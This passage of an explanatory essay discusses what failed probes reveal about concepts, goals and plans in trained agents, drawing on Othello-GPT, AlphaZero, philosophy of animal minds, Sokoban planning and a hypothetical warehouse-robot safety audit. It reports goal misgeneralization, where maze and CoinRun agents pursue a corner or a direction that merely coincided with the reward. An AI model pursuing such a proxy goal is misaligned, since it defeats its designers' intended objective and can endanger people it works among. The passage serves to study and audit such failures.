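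In a real network, an early layer may still encode the position of every piece even though later layers treat 50 of the boards alike. A strong probe on that early layer could exceed 80 percent by computing the threat itself. The 80 percent limit is therefore exact only for activations that no longer distinguish those boards. In other layers, it is a guide to what can be learned from the agent's own categories.

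In this scheme, Othello-GPT's distinctions are finer than colour, as long as its activations also encode whose turn it is. "Mine on Black's turn" contains only black discs and "mine on White's turn" only white ones, while "yours" is the reverse. That is why a nonlinear probe could reach over 98 percent accuracy. If the activations did not encode whose turn it is, "mine" and "yours" would each contain both black and white discs, and so would cut across the colours. No probe could then do better than guess a disc's colour from its owner.

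### Concepts without a name

A probe trained on labels can only test for concepts that somebody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that Othello-GPT also encodes which discs changed colour on the last move. A linear probe for this concept reached an F1 score of 97 percent. When they edited this information, the predicted moves changed accordingly, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The concept is easy to describe, but there was no obvious reason to test for it.

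Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for more difficult cases in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of AlphaZero. They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one continuation to another. They then looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries that separated the two, so that for every position along the lines

v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line)

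Such a vector may represent a concept that guides the choice. The procedure uses no human labels, but many of its vectors could be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed a concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Second, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players, and kept only vectors that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from the human games.

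Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These numbers come from only 12 or 16 positions per player in each round. The smallest improvement was one more position solved, and the largest was five. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other strong computer moves, so some of the gain may come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The results are suggestive evidence that people can learn the concepts. The claim that the concepts are new is based mainly on the second filter, which compares AlphaZero's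 play with human play, not with everything that chess players can put into words.

Each of these concepts is a single direction in AlphaZero's activations, so a linear probe could easily detect it if anyone had the labels to train the probe. A researcher who tested a long list of ordinary chess terms could find that AlphaZero encodes many of them poorly, and still miss distinctions that influence its moves.

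### Do concepts require language?

Whether a failed probe means that the agent lacks the concept of threat depends partly on what it takes to have a concept. Philosophers have argued about this for decades with animals in mind.

Donald Davidson denied that a creature without language can have any concepts. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has escaped into another tree. We say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson thinks there is no good way to decide such questions without language. He adds that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, for example that trees grow and need water, and that we have no reason to credit the dog with most of them.

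Davidson's main argument goes further and has two steps. The first is that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Someone who expects a coin in their pocket and finds none is surprised, and he holds that being surprised involves noticing that their belief was false. The second is that only communication with others gives a creature the idea of a truth independent of its own beliefs. He admits he can't fully prove this step. He had already argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have thoughts unless it can interpret another's speech.

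On this view, every agent without language lacks the concept of threat. No probe is needed to establish this, and a successful probe couldn't refute it. Davidson considers a machine without language, the heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about such missiles might explain one's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thinks this explanation could be reasonable given what the person knows, but would still be false.

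The first step of Davidson's argument is the weak one. A dog that finds its bowl empty can stop, search and go elsewhere the next day, and it isn't obvious that this requires a thought about its own beliefs. Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion doesn't help much with a chess network. Researchers want to know whether the network's activations distinguish threatened positions from safe ones, and the answer doesn't depend on whether we call that distinction a concept.

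Stephen Stich was more willing to grant animals something like beliefs, but he doubted that we can say what they are. His example in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) is a dog with an inner state that, much like a belief, makes it dig in the right place when it wants a buried bone. But the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and it might not distinguish real bones from good imitations. Stich argues that we can comfortably say what someone believes only if their other beliefs are broadly like ours. The dog's are not, so "there is a bone there" doesn't quite give the content of its state, and no other English sentence does much better. This makes it unclear whether the state should count as a belief.

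Stich later argued, in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), that a statement about what someone believes compares their state with one of our own, and that the standard of comparison changes with the context. If so, whether "it lacks the concept of threat" is true of the grid-world agent depends on the speaker's purpose. The agent's category "must escape" agrees with the human concept on 80 of 100 boards. This may be similar enough for someone who wants to predict when the agent will run away, but not for someone who wants a warning whenever an enemy is next to it. On Stich's account neither is mistaken, and a more accurate probe would not settle their disagreement.

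Jacob Beck argues that animals have thoughts with definite contents. In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), he asks why nobody can state those contents precisely. He finds it more likely that animal thoughts have a different format from sentences than that we know too little about animals or lack words we could invent. Many animals, for instance, seem to represent quantities as rough magnitudes, and how well they tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. They distinguish 8 from 16 about as well as 16 from 32, but have much more trouble telling 16 from 18. Neither "there are 16" nor "there are about 16" expresses the exact content of such a state, just as no sentence has quite the content of a photograph.

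If a network represents danger in a similar format, there is a definite fact about what it represents, but saying that it lacks the concept describes that fact badly. The network may have no counterpart of our yes-or-no concept and still represent something about threats. A probe with yes-or-no labels can't distinguish such a network from one that represents nothing about threats. A researcher who takes Beck's suggestion seriously would also probe for graded quantities, such as the distance to the nearest enemy or its logarithm, and check whether the errors grow with the distance.

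Functional accounts define concepts, or the evidence for them, by what a creature can do. Colin Allen proposes three signs in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it

1. systematically distinguishes some Xs from some things that aren't X,
2. can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and
3. can learn to distinguish them better as a result.

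None of these signs requires language, and experiments can test for all of them, so there is a fairly definite answer to whether the sentence about threats is true of a given agent. A probe can give only indirect evidence, and only of the first sign, because Allen is concerned with what the animal does. An agent that reliably avoids adjacent enemies might show the first sign even if every probe for "threat" has failed.

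The other two signs are harder to apply to a trained network. A chess network's estimate of its chances may fall sharply after it has overlooked a threat, which could count as detecting a mistake. But its weights don't change after training, so unless it has some form of memory, it will make the same mistake in the next game. During training, it does learn from its mistakes, but a separate algorithm makes the corrections, so whether the third sign is present depends on whether that algorithm counts as part of the agent. Allen offers the three signs as grounds for attributing a concept, not as a strict definition, so their absence doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

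Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels require concepts to have more internal structure in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007). On their account, a creature with the concept "red" must be able to recognise the property in different objects and treat it as one colour among others. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot who could name either the colour or the shape of an object, depending on what his trainer asked. Alex could answer with English words he had learned, but with a network, researchers have to look for the same structure in the activations.

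An ordinary linear probe of Othello-GPT uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a label ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one set of vectors for the squares, another for the labels, and a rule for combining the two. Both probes were 99 percent accurate, but the new one used 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. When the researchers exchanged only the part for the owner, the network's predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. The network therefore seems to represent "mine" with the same component on every square. A similar experiment on "threat" would test whether an agent's activations separate the piece in danger from the piece that attacks it, and whether exchanging one of them changes the agent's move in the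 way the new threat would require.

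## Can an agent pursue a goal or avoid a threat without representing it?

A probe can also fail because nothing in the activations corresponds to the concept. This can happen even when the agent behaves well, since competent behaviour doesn't always require a matching representation. For example, an agent might reliably escape its enemies without representing danger.

In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program wanted to get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because opponents could plan to harass the queen. Yet none of the program's rules or stored goals was about bringing out the queen. The habit was a side effect of many calculations about other things.

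According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations of the world.

An agent can also avoid a threat without representing it. Suppose enemies in the grid-world never enter the top row, and the agent learns to walk along it whenever it can. It will survive nearly every game, although its activations may be the same whether an enemy is near or far. A researcher could expose the habit by putting an enemy in the top row.

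Or suppose the agent has four separate reflexes, each blocking a move in one direction when an enemy stands there. Let u, d, l and r be 1 when the corresponding reflex is active and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the agent combines them into a general danger signal. A linear probe would still detect "an enemy is next to me" perfectly, because u + d + l + r − 0.5 is positive exactly when at least one reflex is active. So a successful probe doesn't refute Brooks either.

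The case for representation is strongest when behaviour must change with circumstances. If enemies start using the top row, an agent acting only from habit will lose, while one that keeps track of enemies can choose another route. Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that agents develop implicit models of their environment, and perhaps plans, even when their designers gave them neither.

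### A goal that never changes

Probes for goals can fail for a simple technical reason. Suppose the grid-world has a single reward, always in the top-right corner, and its maps have few walls. The agent could learn to give each possible move a score and take the highest:

score(up) = 2 × (1 if the square above is free, otherwise 0)

score(right) = 2 × (1 if the square to the right is free, otherwise 0)

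score(left) = score(down) = 0

This leads to the corner on any open map. The preference for up and right is in the weights of 2, which are the same on every board, so the activations only need to encode which neighbouring squares are free.

To probe for the goal, a researcher needs a label, such as "the goal is in the top-right corner". That label is 1 on every board. A logistic regression can fit it by raising its constant b and ignoring the activations, so it would score 100 percent on any network, including an untrained one. If she instead uses the goal's column as the label, it is always 8. The squared distances of the labels from their mean then add up to 0, and r² is undefined because its formula divides by that sum. In terms of information, with C for the label and h for the activations,

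I(C; h) ≤ H(C) = 0

If the reward is always in the same corner, its position is already known, and the activations can't add any information about it. The researcher could vary the position by moving the reward after training, but the agent would still walk to the corner. Her probe would then test whether the activations encode the position of an object that the agent ignores.

The situation changes if the reward moves during training. Suppose the agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the reward is at the left end half the time and at the right end otherwise. An agent that always walks towards it reveals the reward's position, which is 1 bit of information. Because the last layer determines the move, the data-processing inequality gives

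I(position; last layer) ≥ I(position; move) = 1 bit

On these boards, then, the network must carry some information about the target, but possibly less than the researcher's label requires. Identifying which of 64 squares holds the target can take up to 6 bits of information, while a choice among four moves can reveal at most 2. An agent that looks at the board afresh on every turn needs only a good direction, so a probe for the exact square could fail even though the agent always reaches the target.

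Recent work on goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as part of their input, deliberately discards some information about the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires an ideal goal representation to contain enough information for an optimal policy and to discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. If a robot's goal is a picture of a room with the door open and the lamp on, but the robot can't reach the lamp, a good representation may contain only the door. A probe for the lamp would then fail because the agent has learned to leave out what doesn't help it reach the goal.

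*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) trains the representation together with the policy. An encoder φ turns the situation S and the goal G into a code Z = φ(S, G), and training adjusts both encoder and policy to minimise the average of

−log π(A | S, Z)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action A in the training data. Nothing in this loss favours keeping a detail of the goal that doesn't help to predict the action. Standard methods for agents with several levels typically learn their codes from estimates of future reward instead, so the same goal may leave different traces in two agents that both reach it.

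The part of the agent to probe may also change. In the agent from *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, the lower level chooses the moves but sees the full goal only during training. Once the agent is deployed, the higher level predicts a code for a subgoal and passes it to the lower level. A probe for the final goal could therefore fail on the lower level without showing that the whole agent lacks the goal.

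When goals vary during training, a network can learn to represent them without labels. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network to continue recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid-world. The recordings didn't mention the subgoals, which changed over time. Linear probes for the current subgoal were 30 percent accurate in the early layers and about 50 percent accurate near the middle of the six-layer network. Accuracy rose with depth, so the network probably infers the subgoal from what it has seen so far. The probes were still wrong about half the time, and some of these errors may be unavoidable because the first few moves towards a subgoal often fit several others.

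### Four things called a goal

Researchers use the word "goal" for at least four things, and a probe for one of them says little about the others. Take an agent that moves through a maze and earns a reward when it finds a piece of cheese:

| Meaning of "goal" | In the maze | What a probe could test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Finding the cheese earns points in training | Usually nothing, because the rule belongs to the training program and stays the same |
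| Target object | The cheese on this particular map | Its location, if it varies between maps |
| Planned outcome | The route the agent is about to take | The route, with labels from its later moves |
| Pattern in behaviour | The agent tends to end up in the top-right corner | Nothing that varies within one agent, though tests of behaviour can reveal the pattern |

Reward and goal can differ even in theory. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites work suggesting that reward signals can't fully express every meaningful goal. In practice, an agent may also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward.

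Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward that the designers chose the intended objective. The behavioural objective is the reward that the agent appears to be maximising when conditions change. They define goal-directed behaviour by comparing two explanations of what an agent does. One treats it as pursuing some reward function R, and the other as a "device" that follows a policy without optimising anything. If τ is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, the behaviour counts as goal-directed when, on average,

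p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The agent side averages over many possible reward functions and the device side over many possible policies, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The definition does not refer to activations, so by this standard Dennett's chess program could have the goal of bringing out its queen, and a failed probe would not count against that. The philosophical dispute over concepts without language has the same structure, since on accounts based only on behaviour, an agent can have a goal that no probe finds.

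### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in video games in which the reward always accompanied something else. In one maze, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved it after training, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it and continued to the end. It still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, so it had kept its skills but was not pursuing the intended goal.

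The CoinRun agent's behaviour alone did not fully show whether its new goal was to run to the right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support the first explanation. They also found that two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chooses moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a location. Even a probe that finds a signal for "the goal" may therefore have found the critic's substitute, and the critic does not choose the moves.

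Varying the position of the reward in training helped agents find it in other places. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels was enough for a large improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level also found coins elsewhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

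*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt this maze with more control over the variation. One of its procedures for editing mazes places the cheese at random with a chosen probability α, and otherwise in the top-left corner. Researchers could also use this procedure to study probes, by training agents at several values of α and checking whether the cheese's location becomes easier to read from their activations as they begin to pursue it.

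Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network of one of these maze agents. It had been trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two and tried to predict its choice from three distances. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, as if seeing the cheese nearby drew the agent to it.

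The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. Like a trained probe, this inspection tested for a readable signal of the target object's location.

To check whether the agent used the signal, the researchers replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry something else too, since the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

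A second intervention changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting it to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, although it couldn't send the agent everywhere. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13×13 mazes, the probability per step was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This difference compounds over a ten-step path, giving probabilities of about 1.3 and 2.6 percent for the entire path. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

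Mini and colleagues found no such channels for the corner, the agent's other goal, which would be harder to find. The cheese moved within its 5×5 region during training, so an agent that tracked it would reach it sooner, but the general direction, up and to the right, never changed. The preference for the corner could therefore lie entirely in the weights, as in the grid-world example, and a search through activations for a "corner" signal might fail however strongly the agent prefers it. Comparing agents would be more promising, because the preferred region varies between them. Mini and colleagues had over a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions, and their behavioural findings were mostly the same across these networks.

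### Plans in Sokoban

The most complete evidence about planned outcomes comes from Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent. Its final goal, all four boxes on targets, is the same in every level, so a probe for it would have nothing to predict. But the route to a solution varies between levels, so a probe can be trained to predict the route.

Besides the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, the researchers probed for the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, or "never". They used small probes that saw the activations for a single square and larger ones that saw a 3×3 patch. The baseline was the same kind of probe on the raw board. Averaging their scores for the five labels gives these macro F1 scores:

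| Concept and size of probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes, 3×3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The smallest baseline did worse than you would think from the averages. For the agent's steps, it scored 0.90 on "never" but only 0.23 on right and 0 on up, down and left. This is expected, because its only input was what stood on the square itself. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probes on activations still did much better. Enlarging the probes further, to 5×5 and 7×7 squares, helped the baseline much more than it helped the probes on activations. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan for each square at the matching position in the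 network.

The plan also changes as one would expect if the agent were still working it out. The network makes three internal passes per move. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five moves, giving it 15 extra passes, the decoded plan became a better predictor of the agent's later actions. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans could be decoded.

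The steering experiments on levels with a short and a long route suggest that the agent uses these plans. Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They designed 200 levels in which it could immediately push a box onto a target, but doing so would block a corridor and make the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time and most of them with it. When they added vectors from the probes to mark a step into the corridor or a push that moved the box out of the way, the agent solved some of the levels without extra time.

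How well these edits worked depended on the layer. In layer 2, vectors for the agent's path worked very well, while vectors for the box did no better than random ones. In layer 3, the box vectors worked much better than the path vectors. Yet on the levels with two routes, box vectors in layer 2 had steered the agent in 73 percent of attempts. So an intervention on the same agent, layer and concept can fail on one set of levels and succeed on another. Someone who had tried only the corridor levels might have concluded that layer 2's information about boxes was an unused by-product.

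The study also tested other concepts that the agent might have used instead. One simpler pair recorded only whether the agent would step onto a square again, or push a box off it again, without the direction. Probes for this pair did slightly better than those for the directions. Bush and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the agent has learned the directions too, and suggest that it sometimes represents that it will visit a square before it has determined how. Another pair reversed the labels, recording which way the agent would leave a square and from which direction a box would arrive. When the probes used information from only one square, they did moderately worse with these labels for the agent's steps and slightly worse for the boxes. The original labels fit the game better, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

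In a third alternative, the researchers trained probes on an entire layer to predict which move the agent would make one to ten steps later. These probes beat the raw-board baseline only by a small margin, even though the same agent's future path was easy to read square by square. If the researchers had tried only these probes, they might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

Suppose the agent's plan consists of an arrow on each square of its route. To find its fifth move, one must start at the agent's position, follow four arrows and read the next. A weighted sum can't do that in general, because the square to read depends on the earlier arrows. Bush and colleagues add that the plan may contain several paths without showing which one the agent will take first. They conclude that the agent doesn't plan by forming a list of numbered moves. The probe's failure is good evidence against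 such a list in linear form.

The comparison between the probes isn't quite fair, because the square-by-square probes had far more examples per weight. They had 64 labelled squares on each of 106,600 boards, or about 6.8 million examples for 160 weights. The probes for numbered moves had one example per board for 10,240 weights, or about ten per weight, and successive boards in a game are similar. More data might raise the scores of these larger probes somewhat. The lack of data is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the two results are so far apart, but training the larger probes on more games would be an easy check.

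Researchers have also found readable plans in agents that use language. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded an agent's position, its goal's location and several of its planned moves from a language model's activations. The activations contained more information about the surroundings and the longer plan before the model reasoned in text, and mainly information about the next action afterwards. A probe for the goal may therefore do worse just before the agent acts, when many researchers would think to apply it.

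### Values without outcomes

Some agents choose actions by comparing Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can, usually with less weight on later rewards. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that when several policies are equally good, it is impossible in general to work out from the Q-values what the agent expects to happen.

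Their proof uses an example in which an agent starts at a fork and the best path along either branch earns a reward of 2. After training, the value of the starting position is 2 whichever branch the agent intends to take, so no method that receives only this value can recover the intended path.

Even the Q-values of individual actions can hide important differences. Suppose going left leads to a coin worth 10 points with probability 0.9 and to a trap worth −10 otherwise, while going right always leads to a coin worth 8. Both actions have a Q-value of 8, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A researcher who saw only the Q-values couldn't tell that one of the actions involves a threat.

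Yau and colleagues propose recording the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a "belief map" H, which counts how often the agent expects to visit each situation and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. Every update to a Q-value also updates the map, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) × R(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all situations s′ and actions a′, and R is the reward for each pair. In the example, the map for "left" contains 0.9 visits to the coin and 0.1 to the trap, and the map for "right" contains one visit to the other coin. The equality is exact when the program stores Q and H as tables that start at zero. It isn't guaranteed for neural networks, although the method worked well in their experiments.

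A belief map can differ from what would happen. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early, and its map showed that it did so because it overestimated the risk of going bust. Simulating future games would not have explained this caution, because it would have given the actual risk.

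The impossibility proof covers only a network's Q-values, which are its outputs, and not its activations. Two networks could give the same values at the fork and still differ in an earlier layer, where a probe might find which branch each expects. Someone who has all the Q-values and knows the rules of the environment can also trace the best action from one situation to the next, except where two actions tie. Still, the proof shows that an agent can learn to choose well without keeping a record of the outcomes that made its choices good, so such a record may not exist anywhere in the network for a probe to find.

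### What competence implies

Richens and colleagues give a mathematical argument that an agent must contain knowledge of its environment if it can achieve many different goals. They consider agents that are given a goal and act to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the key, then the door", or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

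The theorem also requires that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, that the agent can get from every state to every other, and that it observes the state fully. The agent must choose its actions without randomness. Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then one can calculate an estimate of p from the agent's choices alone, and for n > 1 the error is at most

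√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose an enemy follows with a probability of 0.7 when the agent steps left from a certain state. To find this number, the researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it moves up first, the enemy must follow at most k times in the next 100 left steps from that state. If it moves down first, the enemy must follow more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely alternative. As the researcher raises k from 0 to 100, the agent's first move changes from down to up near k = 70, so she estimates the probability at about 0.7.

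With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound for this probability is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, even if the agent fails often, as long as δ stays below 1. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the predicted rate.

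The theorem gives someone with a failed probe a reason to doubt that a versatile agent knows nothing about threats. If a researcher can work out from the agent's choices how likely an enemy is to follow, that knowledge must be somewhere in the agent. But the theorem concerns how the environment changes, not whether the agent has a concept such as "threat". The researcher could use the recovered probabilities to compute which boards are dangerous, but then she, not the agent, would be doing the computation, much as a very powerful probe would.

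The theorem also doesn't show that any activations contain the knowledge. Richens and colleagues stress that it proves the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The probabilities could be stored in the weights and affect the activations only when a goal makes them relevant. A probe for them could therefore fail during ordinary play without contradicting the theorem.

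The theorem also leaves a gap for rare dangers, which may be the ones that matter to a safety researcher. If the enemy follows only once in 1,000 steps, the bound with the same n and δ is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat the event as impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to narrow agents. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. They construct such an agent whose policy stays optimal whatever the probabilities are. The theorem's bets also require an agent that accepts many goals, but a chess network and the maze agent that heads for the corner each have only one. Such agents can still have representations, as AlphaZero's network clearly does of mate threats, but their competence doesn't prove it, so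 researchers have to look for those representations.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives of a bet always achieves at least half the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

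√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, with L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

The same bound holds when the agent sees its environment only partially, even if every state looks identical to it. This is possible because the bets have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make the required steps often enough. It only has to know which alternative is more likely, and Cifuentes points out that it may achieve the goal without realising it. The result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, because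 an agent to which everything looks the same then doesn't need to know the probabilities.

In a grid-world like this, the agent's choices could reveal how often enemies follow it, while its activations contained no more information about the enemies' current positions than its own past moves imply. A probe for "an enemy can reach me next move" would then probably fail, and that negative result would be correct, even though the agent meets every condition of the theorem.

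## What may a safety audit conclude from a failed probe?

A company wants to run a robot in a warehouse where people also work. The robot carries loaded shelves from place to place. It learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator, and it neither reads nor writes language. Before the company puts it to work, an auditor probes its network for "person in danger". The simulator supplies the labels, which are 1 if a vehicle or a falling load will hit someone within three seconds unless something changes, and 0 otherwise. On a balanced test set, her linear probe is right about 71 percent of the scenes. Simply counting the people in view gives the right answer for 70 percent, so the probe has failed. (The robot and all the figures about it are imaginary.)

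The auditor now has to write something in her report, and it is tempting to argue like this:

1. No probe found "person in danger" in the robot's network.
2. So the robot lacks the concept.
3. So the robot can't act on it.

A union representative might infer from this conclusion that the robot won't protect workers. An engineer who worries that the robot has learned to drive straight at people, because they jump aside, might be reassured that it hasn't. The failed probe is weak evidence for either claim.

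### Where the argument breaks

The premise that no probe can find the concept tends to be stronger than the evidence for it. The auditor trained one linear probe on one layer. Even if she had trained twenty and all had failed, a probe she didn't train might have succeeded.

An auditor cannot conclude from a failed probe alone that the robot lacks the concept, because there are three other possible explanations. The test may have been too weak, the robot may encode the concept nonlinearly, or it may divide scenes differently from the people who wrote the label.

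The inference from lacking the concept to being unable to act on it is partly right. Mahran assumes that a system's output depends on its situation only through what it perceives. If so, a robot that computes exactly the same things in a dangerous scene and a safe one must act the same way in both. But the same action may suit both scenes. For example, a robot that moves very slowly around every corner will rarely hurt anyone there, whether or not it detects people.

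Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with a driver called Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, try every road in turn, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Someone who only sees her arrive can't tell how she found the way. Yetman distinguishes conforming to a rule from acting because of it, and only the latter requires a representation of the rule.

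A robot that lacks the concept of a person being in danger may still keep workers safe, or it may injure them. But it can't treat a person differently because that person is in danger.

### How strong is the failure of every probe?

Researchers seem to disagree about how much many failures show. Yetman defends probing as a way to find representations in language models, but the argument doesn't depend on language. Probes are usually much simpler than the networks they read, so Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the adult may also succeed where the child gets stuck. One failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. But if all attempted probes fail, Yetman considers that "strong (though defeasible) evidence" of absence. It would count against both the concept and any other feature that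 merely accompanied it in the training data. The network would then probably be doing something else, such as looking up memorised responses.

Mahran sounds stricter, saying that a probe certifies absence only if it loses nothing of the representation it reads. Hardly any probe meets that condition. But Mahran's claim is about proof and Yetman's is about evidence, so both can be right. Even if twenty failures made absence 99 percent likely, they would not prove it. Both would accept that a success is more informative than a failure, but neither gives a number for what counts as "strong" evidence.

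How much evidence several failed probes provide depends mostly on how different the probes are. If the auditor trains ten linear probes on the same layer with the same labels, the probes will be nearly identical, and ten failures will provide about as much evidence as one. Mahran proves something similar for monitors. Adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can distinguish only if the new monitor separates two situations that no existing member separates. Likewise, another failed probe adds evidence only if it had a real chance of succeeding where the others failed.

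Probes that differ in size, layer or amount of training data often share the same labels, and therefore the same definition of danger. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed on every layer until researchers changed the labels. Trying different kinds of probe isn't always enough either, since both linear and ordinary nonlinear probes failed on Csordás and colleagues' smallest recurrent networks.

Yetman's point about accompanying features helps with one of the explanations. Suppose the robot has a linearly encoded category that overlaps well with danger, such as "someone is in my path". A probe for danger would pick this up and score clearly above the floor, unless the simple inputs already predicted danger equally well. A score at the floor is therefore evidence against a mild mismatch between the robot's category and danger, but not against a severe one.

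Yetman's claim seems right if the auditor has varied the probes, the layers and the labels, and has shown that the same methods find comparable concepts. It is too strong for the two or three probes that a hurried audit might include.

### An update with invented numbers

The auditor can make her reasoning explicit by giving each explanation a probability. The numbers here are invented. She starts by assigning 0.50 to the possibility that a linear probe could read the concept, 0.15 to nonlinear encoding, 0.20 to mismatch and 0.15 to absence. She then estimates how likely the probe was to fail under each explanation. If a linear probe can read the concept, she puts the chance of failure at 0.1, which covers all the faults that make a test too weak. She chooses 0.9 for both nonlinear encoding and mismatch, assuming the mismatch is fairly severe, and 1.0 for absence.

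Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of failure and divides by the sum of all four products. For absence, this gives

0.15 × 1.0 / (0.50 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 1.0) = 0.15 / 0.515 ≈ 0.29

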